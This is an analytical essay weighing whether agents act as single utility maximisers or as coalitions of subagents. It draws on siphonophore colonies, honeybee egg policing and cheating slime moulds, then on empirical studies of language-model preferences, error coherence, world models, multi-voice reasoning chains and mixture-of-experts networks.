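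## The Portuguese man o' war: when parts act as one

Wyeth's main biological example against Ngo is the Portuguese man o' war, which zoologists class as a colony of many small animals, though it looks like a jellyfish. It drifts on warm seas under a gas-filled float and catches fish with stinging tentacles. Wyeth thinks the colony works so well that we can ignore its members and treat the whole as one agent. In his view, selection turns the members of a tight enough coalition into parts of a machine, and the result is no longer a coalition. He expects the same to happen to any subagents inside a highly optimised mind.

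Ngo declined to argue about the biological examples, saying that his intuitions and Wyeth's were too far apart for them to settle the disagreement in writing. The biology is still worth checking, because the man o' war supports Wyeth's argument only if the members of the colony once had different interests.

### Mouths without tentacles

The members of the colony are called zooids, and each corresponds to a whole animal that lives alone in related species. *Morphology and development of the Portuguese man of war, Physalia physalis* (Munro, Vue and colleagues, 2019) describes how they divide the work. Zooids without mouths catch prey with tentacles that can reach 30 metres, and zooids with mouths but no tentacles digest it. Branching clusters of other zooids handle reproduction, and each colony is either male or female. When a tentacle hauls up a fish, the feeding zooids spread their mouths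 over it (one observer counted more than 50 on a fish 10 centimetres long), and the digested food flows into a cavity that the whole colony shares.

Munro and colleagues argue that the mouth-bearers and tentacle-bearers descend from an ordinary feeding zooid that had a mouth and a tentacle. The first zooid in a young colony still has both. Each later zooid has lost something it would need to live alone, which fits Wyeth's description of parts in a machine.

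But these zooids all grew from a single embryo rather than starting as separate animals that joined together. The man o' war is a siphonophore, and *Improved phylogenetic resolution within Siphonophora (Cnidaria) with implications for trait evolution* (Munro, Siebert and colleagues, 2018) explains that every siphonophore colony develops this way. The embryo becomes the first zooid, and the colony then buds off the others, which are genetically identical and stay attached. Nobody has watched this happen in the man o' war, whose eggs and earliest larvae remain unknown, so biologists have pieced together its growth from preserved specimens. The smallest on record is 2 millimetres long and consists of a float and one developing zooid, and slightly larger ones have three new buds beside that zooid.

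The zooids therefore differ much as liver and brain cells do, by using different parts of the same genome. In *Siphonophore genome structure and the evolution of functional specialization*, Ahuja, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found that about 3,800 of some 26,000 genes in a related siphonophore are more active in some tissues and stages of the colony than in others. They found no feature of the genome itself that clearly accounts for the colony's complexity.

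A feeding zooid leaves no offspring, but the reproductive zooids pass on the same genes it carries, so it has nothing to gain by keeping food for itself. The man o' war shows how far division of labour can go among clones, but we can learn very little about bargaining from it, because its members had nothing to bargain over. Testing Wyeth's claim requires groups whose members' interests differ.

### Seven per cent of the male eggs

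Honeybees are a better test. Worker bees cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Take a gene at random from a worker. Her own son has a 1/2 chance of inheriting a copy, and a son of the queen has a 1/4 chance of carrying one. For the son of another worker, the chance depends on how many males the queen mated with. If $n$ males fathered equal shares of the workers, it is on average

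$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4n}$$

If a colony's workers all have the same father, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 3/8, so she would gain more genetically from them than from the queen's sons, to whom her relatedness is 1/4. With two fathers, her relatedness to her sisters' sons is also 1/4, and with ten it is only 0.15. A honeybee colony usually has ten to twenty fathers, so a worker would pass on the most genes by laying eggs herself and destroying other workers' eggs.

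Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers do both. He used four colonies of 30,000 to 40,000 workers, whose queens carried a form of an enzyme that let him distinguish their eggs from those of many of the workers. He put combs for male eggs into the hives and collected the eggs after either two hours or sixteen hours overnight. At least 8 of the 413 eggs from the two-hour collections were not the queen's, and at least 4 of the 1,549 from the overnight ones. Correcting for worker-laid eggs that would have looked like the queen's raised the estimated share laid by workers to 2.75% and 0.29%.

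The overnight figure is lower because workers had been removing eggs in the meantime. To find out how fast, Visscher put 92 worker-laid eggs into two of the hives and counted the survivors every quarter of an hour. About half of those remaining disappeared every 27 minutes, a rate $r$ of 0.026 per minute. If workers lay steadily over a period $T$, the share of their eggs still there at the end is

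$$\frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

This is 31% for two hours and 4% for sixteen. Dividing the corrected figures by these shares gives two estimates of the proportion of male eggs that workers laid, 9% and 7%. The best fit to both sets of data was 7.4%, though anything from about 4% to 14% would be consistent with them. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

Visscher concluded that constant conflict maintains the colony's cooperation. Relatedness may not be the only reason workers police each other. According to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), they also do it because policing makes the colony more efficient.

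The colony loses little to this policing. Earlier experiments had suggested that workers destroy about half of the queen's eggs by mistake, but researchers had moved those eggs with forceps. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that when the eggs were left alone, workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs from the cells for males and 4.1% from the cells for workers, over two of the three days before hatching. The queen soon replaced most of them, so only about 1.5% of the cells of either kind lost an egg and had no replacement three days later.

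### Cheating in slugs and in sperm

When unrelated cells build a body together, some can exploit others, as happens in slime moulds. The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until it runs out of food. Then tens of thousands of cells gather into a slug. About a fifth of them die to form a stalk, and most of the others become spores at the top. In 2000 Joan Strassmann, Yong Zhu and David Queller mixed pairs of wild strains and used genetic markers to track which strain's cells became spores. In half of the mixtures, one strain clearly cheated the other by contributing less than its share to the stalk.

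In 2011 Jennifer Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues reported that when they kept mixing the amoebae for many generations, so that neighbours were seldom close relatives, mutants spread that could destroy the stalk-and-spore stage altogether. Such mutants do badly when each slug descends from a single cell, because they then have only copies of themselves to exploit. Most animals also start from a single cell, which protects them in the same way.

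Even in an animal that grows from one egg, some genes can spread at the expense of others. The animal carries two copies of most genes, and each copy normally has an even chance of reaching a given offspring. In 1959 Laurence Sandler, Yuichiro Hiraizumi and Iris Sandler described an exception in wild fruit flies, a chromosome they called Segregation Distorter. When they crossed males carrying one copy of it with ordinary females, typically at least 95% of the offspring inherited it, rather than the usual half. The distorter disables sperm that carry the other chromosome.

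Genes on other chromosomes gain nothing from this but are harmed by the fly's reduced fertility. Selection therefore favours genes that suppress the distorter, and biologists have found such suppressors in wild flies. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which each member acts in its own interest, but the majority combine against any member whose actions hurt the rest.

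These cases suggest why some groups act as units. In the man o' war, the parts are so closely related that none benefits from cheating. In the fly, the main reason is shared fate. All of its genes leave by the same sperm and eggs, so a gene can usually spread only by helping the fly to reproduce, though the distorter spreads in another way. In the hive, workers still have a motive to cheat, but policing keeps them from gaining by it. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* treats such policing as one of the mechanisms that moderate conflict within groups, without which evolution could not have produced its major new kinds of organism.

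The parts of a mind live or die with the same body, but they may not have the same goals. That makes them more like bees or genes than like zooids. Wyeth has said that coalitions are a real rival to expected utility only if their compromises produce behaviour that no maximiser would show. The hive meets this test, because a single agent trying to raise as many of the queen's young as possible would not lay thousands of eggs only to destroy them. But it meets the test only narrowly. Visscher estimated that about one worker in ten thousand lays such eggs, and treating the colony as one agent would lead to few other errors. So the bees are evidence against Wyeth's claim that close cooperation among equals is unstable in nature, but they support his view that such a group looks like a single agent from a distance.

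### Drawing lots for a leader

Wyeth also has an argument that doesn't depend on biology. He grants that subagents would form a true coalition if they chose whatever maximises the product of their gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution and Garrabrant's geometric rationality, because their joint choices would violate the independence axiom. But he thinks this arrangement is unstable, because the subagents might pick one of themselves at random to lead, and the result would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

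Ngo replies that picking a leader at random is very far from the best deal the subagents could get. Whether he is right depends on what they want. Alice and Bob lose nothing by tossing a coin for all ten cakes if they value every cake equally. But if each one's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, the coin toss is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10}$, or 1.58, to each of them, while five cakes each is worth $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24. For Wei Dai's paperclip and staple systems, a coin toss may be the only deal that both accept. Ngo's reply therefore holds only where good compromises exist, which is probably the usual case.

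Ngo's random ballot also picks a leader by lot, but only for one decision at a time, so the subagents can punish a broken deal at the next draw. They can't punish a permanent leader this way, so the losers have to trust the leader to keep any promises made beforehand.

Ngo concedes that coalitions are unstable in one sense, which he compares to countries falling into dictatorship. But he thinks they are more stable in another, because countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. A reader objected that, over the whole of history, rule by a single will is normal and coalitions are fragile exceptions. Democracies became dominant only from the eighteenth century, the reader argued, and will last only until AI can do all office work and perhaps most manual work. Human wages would then fall below what people need to live on, and dictatorships or plutocracies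 would become viable again and might overtake the democracies.

The reader's forecast is speculative, but it points to an assumption in Ngo's argument. Sharing power benefits a ruler who needs something others can withhold, such as their work or knowledge. The same should apply inside an agent. A planning subagent that doesn't need the others' warnings has no reason to keep bargaining with them. Ngo accepts that coalitions lose their advantage once planning is good enough.

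Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, gives a reason to think the parts will stay useful for longer than Wyeth expects. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system adapts, and proves within his framework that the higher levels of a system can be only as adaptable as the freedom of the lower levels allows. For example, a swarm of drones with one leader fails if the leader is damaged, whereas drones that coordinate with their neighbours can carry on. He offers such examples as aids to intuition, not as evidence.

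Bennett also describes how too much control from above can break up a group. Suppose one part can survive at 10 to 20 degrees, a second at 15 to 25 and a third at 18 to 30. All three can live together at 18 to 20 degrees. If a rule keeps the first part below 17 degrees, no temperature suits all three, but the first two can still live together at 15 to 17. Bennett compares this, only as an analogy, to cancer, in which cells stop acting as part of the body.

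This counts against machines whose parts cannot adapt at all. It is a weaker defence of coalitions, since parts can adapt to local conditions while serving the same goal, as the cells of a healthy body mostly do. Wyeth makes a similar distinction when he says that an agent may well want several incompatible models of the world, but not conflict between them. He suspects that designers can find an architecture that keeps the models and avoids the harm from conflict, though he doesn't describe one.

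### The level that selection favours

Ngo has pointed to multicellular animals as agents made of smaller agents. Wyeth answers that animals have many cells because of a physical limit on cell size, not because of the benefits of a coalition. If a cell doubles in width, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so a very large cell could not take in food and expel waste fast enough. Computers face no such limit, and nobody thinks transistors are agents. Wyeth also cites Garrabrant's observation that a kidney looks less like an agent than one of its cells does. If so, agency can decrease from cell to organ and increase again from organ to animal, which is awkward for a theory meant to apply equally at every scale.

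Natural selection explains why this might happen. Kidney cells descend from free-living cells that had to find food and avoid danger, but no kidney ever had to survive alone. For the same reason, one reader of Ngo's theory expected the individual to remain a special level for evolved agents.

The man o' war complicates that objection, because the special level can change. Its zooids descend from complete animals that selection acted on individually. Selection now acts on the colony, and the zooids have become something like organs. In honeybees the change is less complete, since selection acts mainly on colonies but still favors a worker whose egg goes unnoticed. A theory of agency could perhaps have the same form at every scale and treat the strength of selection at each level as a quantity to measure. For the bees, such a theory should imply that the colony behaves as one agent when it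 looks for nectar and as several thousand when it decides whose sons to raise.

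## Language models: one agent, several, or neither

Researchers can test both pictures of agency more directly on language models than on bees. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason at length and use software. Researchers can offer it the same choice many times, and with some models they can alter its internal activity and see what changes. A language model that resembled AIXI would make choices that fit one utility function and have a model of the world to plan with. One that resembled Ngo's coalition would contain parts with their own aims.

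### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and 18 open models. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the models had to answer only "A" or "B". Because models sometimes change their answers, the researchers repeated each question, usually ten times, and presented the options in both orders.

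They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average utility of 1 and $y$ of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

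Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted the rest, and the predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed such a circle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

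Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested models' preferences over lotteries. They compared the utility a model gave to a lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as each candidate's chance of winning a future election. This is good evidence of a trend towards expected utility. But the average gap can be small even if some choices violate the independence axiom, as people's choices do in Allais's case.

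Other results fit the theory less well. The researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether each answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that answer a little over 60% of the time.

GPT-4o also discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a sum that arrives in $n$ months by $1 + kn$. If $k$ is 0.2, \$1,500 in six months is worth \$682 now, so the agent prefers \$1,000 today. If both payments are delayed by two more years, they are worth \$214 and \$172, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. Once the two years have passed, it will prefer the smaller payment again, and someone who foresees this could charge it for the switch. Mazeika and colleagues tested only delays that start from the present, so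 they did not observe such a reversal, but the curve they fitted implies one. Hyperbolic discounting described models better as they grew more capable, so on this measure the more capable models were further from a planner with stable preferences over time.

### Changing the question

Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" makes it harder to tell whether it prefers either outcome. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model which always gives the same letter is expressing indifference.

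It could also be expressing a gap in its preferences, and Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option would help tell the two apart. The difference matters because a committee with vetoes has such gaps and an expected-utility maximiser has none.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring that an option's utility not depend on its label. A model that always answers "A" fails it, even if its averaged answers fit a utility function perfectly.

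Mazeika and colleagues checked whether wording mattered for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They rephrased the questions, translated them into six other languages, added typos, renamed the options and put long software logs before the questions. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. This suggests that the overall ranking is stable, though individual choices can flip without lowering a correlation much.

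Asking the question directly is a more serious change. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright. The forced choices and the denial are both answers to questions, and the fitting procedure doesn't show which of them would guide the model if it had lives to save. A defender of the utility function can say that the forced choices reveal the real preference and the denial is only polite, but would need other evidence to show this.

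Studies also differ in how consistent a model must be to pass. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's judgments fit a single ranking of seven moral principles, in which the model sides with the higher-ranked principle with probability at least $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1/2, a model that sides with the higher-ranked principle 51% of the time passes, although its judgments are nearly random. Accuracy in *Utility Engineering* has a similar weakness, because it counts only which option the model chooses more often.

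Models may also do worse when the required utility function is more specific. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that one stable utility, measured in dollars, cannot reproduce the numerical judgments that models make for a person whose tastes they have read about. This result is more relevant to whether models make reliable assistants than to whether they have preferences themselves.

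### Working for a prize

An agent's utilities should affect more than its answers to questions about them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the forced choices, using outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and 88.9% in the worst case.

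They then gave each model a writing task, such as an essay or a translation from Chinese, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome went with each.

| What the researchers varied | Version they expected to be better | How often it won | Clear effect, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
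|---|---|---|---|
| The prize | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Encouragement | Explicit appeal to do well | 76.8% | 25 |
| The model's role | "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

A tie would be 50%, so the prize made no detectable difference. The other two rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models maximise these utilities. If a model doesn't mind effort, it should do its best for either prize, as long as both are better than losing. But the models did better when urged to do well, so they hadn't been doing their best. If a model does mind effort, it should work harder for the prize it values more, and the models didn't. A maximiser could still behave this way if it thought the sponsor was fictional or that extra effort would not affect who won.

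The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a learned response to harmful requests rather than a calculation about outcomes. They also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. So the fitted utilities seem to predict what a model will advise or refuse better than how well it will do a task.

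### Consistent errors and random ones

Another way to look for a single goal is to study failures. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas an agent with no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

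$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The table shows how the measure behaves for three imaginary models on a multiple-choice question with one right answer and three wrong ones. It uses the squared-error version of the measure, one of several that Hägele and colleagues tried.

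| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Right 70% of the time, each wrong answer 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Right 97% of the time, each wrong answer 1% | 0.0012 | 0.0588 | 0.06 | 98% |

The last model has the highest error-incoherence even though it is the most reliable. A high score means that whatever errors remain are scattered, not that the model behaves erratically. To know how much scatter there is, we also need the total error.

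The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On every type of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder problems need longer reasoning, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer-than-usual attempts at a problem with other attempts at the same problem. On science questions and software repairs, the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about equally successful.

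Model size had a less uniform effect. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), larger models made fewer errors on all questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps. The training method may partly explain this result, because the networks learned by copying correct single steps and so never practised recovering from their own mistakes.

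The paper concludes that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason it gives is that language models are dynamical systems, and only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. This argument is weak, because only a tiny fraction speak grammatical English either, yet training easily produces systems that do. A better reason is that small random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. Whether such errors will cause most failures in much more capable systems depends on how good those systems become at noticing their own mistakes.

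The measure is also limited because it defines bias only by comparison with a right answer that the researchers supply. Hägele and colleagues believe that, for these tasks, the models' training rewarded much the same things as the tests. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, this kind of consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. An AIXI with a badly chosen reward signal would fail in the same way. So the results are evidence against attributing these models' mistakes to a hidden maximiser, but they provide little evidence about what happens when developers reward the wrong behaviour.

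### A world model in the choices

AIXI plans with a weighted collection of world-models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world-model, whatever its internal design.

Their agent receives a goal and a history and chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem is that anyone who can observe how this agent responds to different goals can work out the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

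$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof recovers these probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes releases a token. We tell the agent to pull it 50 times and let it succeed either by getting more than $k$ tokens or by getting $k$ or fewer, provided that its first action shows which it is aiming for. A capable agent aims for the likelier one. If it aims for "more than $k$" when $k$ is 14 or less, and for "$k$ or fewer" when $k$ is 15 or more, the lever must release a token about 15 times in 50, so the probability is about 0.3. We can work this out from the agent's choices even if we have never seen anyone pull the lever.

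If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.14. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a pull releases a token once in a thousand times, the perfect agent's error could be six times the probability. An agent can therefore be generally competent and still know almost nothing about unlikely disasters.

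Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. They tested their method on an agent in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, not on a language model. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered an accurate model of the world when the agent did well on average.

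The theorem makes strong assumptions about the world: it has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if the agent can be destroyed. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state at every step, whereas a language model has access only to the text and images it receives. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of their world.

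Language models may suit the theorem better than AIXI does in one respect. AIXI has a single goal, to maximise its total reward, and could in principle pursue it without revealing much about parts of the world that don't affect that reward. Users keep giving a language model new goals. If it can achieve most of them over many steps, its behaviour must contain much information about how the world works.

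But that is a claim about behaviour. Richens and colleagues say they show that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. To learn how a system chooses its actions, researchers have to examine its internal workings. They have done this with networks trained on board games, reading the board position from a network's internal activity and changing that activity to see whether the network's moves changed to match. This shows that the network represents the current state, but not that it models what each action will lead to.

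The theorem also does not support AIXI over a coalition, because it requires the agent to be competent but does not assume that its preferences are consistent. If Ngo's subagents each knew one part of the world and bargained well enough to achieve many goals together, the coalition's policy would contain a world model that no single member had.

### Voices in a chain of reasoning

Some recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these often read like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems. They compared each with an ordinary model derived from the same or a closely related network, and used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify features of the text.

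DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains contained questions followed by answers about 35 percentage points more often than those of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, with the length of the reasoning held equal. Shifts of perspective were 21 points more common. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger, at 46 and 38 points. The classifier also sorted the text into voices with distinct personalities and expertise. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, the classifier found seven voices, including one that proposed new phrasings and another that objected whenever a phrase added something not in the original.

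Kim and colleagues checked the classifier on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the actual number (0.86), and when there were two speakers, it attributed 82% of the words correctly. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show how the classifier would treat one person thinking aloud and changing their mind, which is the alternative we most need to rule out.

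They also ran a causal test on a smaller model, which had 8 billion parameters and had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Using a tool that splits the network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, they found one that is active around expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They then strengthened or weakened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game of using arithmetic to reach a target number from a few given ones. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

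Strengthening the feature produced more questions, conflicts and changes of perspective. It also made the model check its work, backtrack and set intermediate goals more often. In the researchers' statistical analysis, these behaviors accounted for about a fifth of the gain in accuracy. When they strengthened random conversational features instead, accuracy was only about four points higher than with random features of other kinds. So most of the improvement seems to come from this particular feature, which may work mainly by interrupting unproductive lines of thought.

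Kim and colleagues also trained small models, with 3 billion parameters, and rewarded them only for correct, properly formatted answers. Conversational habits increased anyway, and models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues.

This supports part of Ngo's view. He expects an agent to benefit when one part can object to another's plan without sharing its way of thinking, and the voice that protects the meaning of a sentence does something like this. Training for accuracy alone can evidently produce such exchanges. But Wyeth denied that an agent needs parts with conflicting goals, and the voices in these experiments all work on the same problem for the same reward. He never denied that an agent might want several incompatible models of a problem.

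To count as subagents in Ngo's sense, the voices would need aims that persist across problems and sometimes make them work against each other. Researchers could look for a voice that exaggerates its confidence to get its way, or for decisions that only a bargain between voices would explain. If a sceptical voice raises an objection and all the voices then accept the right answer, that is equally consistent with a single agent that has learned to doubt itself.

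### Experts without aims

In his exchange with Ngo, Wyeth also argued from machine-learning practice. He said that the best-performing systems do not look like coalitions, and that mixtures of experts, a type of network that might seem to be a coalition, do not appear to be worth using.

Practice has contradicted his claim about how much computing is needed. Developers use the mixture-of-experts design because it saves computing. DeepSeek-R1 has this design, as do DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two of the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them, or one in eighteen, for each token (a word or piece of a word).

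But the success of these networks does not help Ngo, because an "expert" is only a block of weights. Many layers of the network contain a large number of such blocks, 256 in DeepSeek-R1's case, together with a small router. For each token, the router gives every block a score, runs the few with the highest scores (eight here, plus one block that always runs) and combines their results. If $x$ is the layer's input, $E_i(x)$ the output of block $i$ and $g_i(x)$ the weight the router gives it, the chosen blocks contribute

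$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{chosen}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

The next layer has its own router and blocks, so the network makes a new selection dozens of times for every token. Training adjusts all the blocks and routers together to improve the output of the whole network. No block receives its own reward, and developers usually adjust the routers to spread the work fairly evenly. In the auction of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, by contrast, a hypothesis that predicts its rewards well can win control more often. A block might specialise in punctuation or computer code, but it doesn't need aims to do so.

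The reasoning experiments suggest that routed blocks and argumentative voices are largely unrelated. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same arrangement of experts, yet the voices are far more common in DeepSeek-R1. They are even more common in QwQ-32B, which has no routed experts. The voices come from training, and if a language model does contain subagents, they are probably patterns spread across the network that do not match its blocks. Lee and colleagues allowed for the same possibility with the subagents in their theory.

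A group of complete agents is a more natural place to look for a coalition. The simplest such group is several independent attempts by the same model, with their answers averaged. Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 attempts. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. In the earlier example, averaging eight attempts by the model that is right 70% of the time would cut its error-incoherence from 80% to 33%. A group of copies can therefore look more like a single agent with a fixed goal than any one copy does, although it keeps the consistent mistakes the copies share. Averaging is harder for agents that act in the world, because they often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

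A large group of agents that can communicate might also divide, with only some members joining a common effort. Treating the whole group as one agent would then misdescribe the rest.
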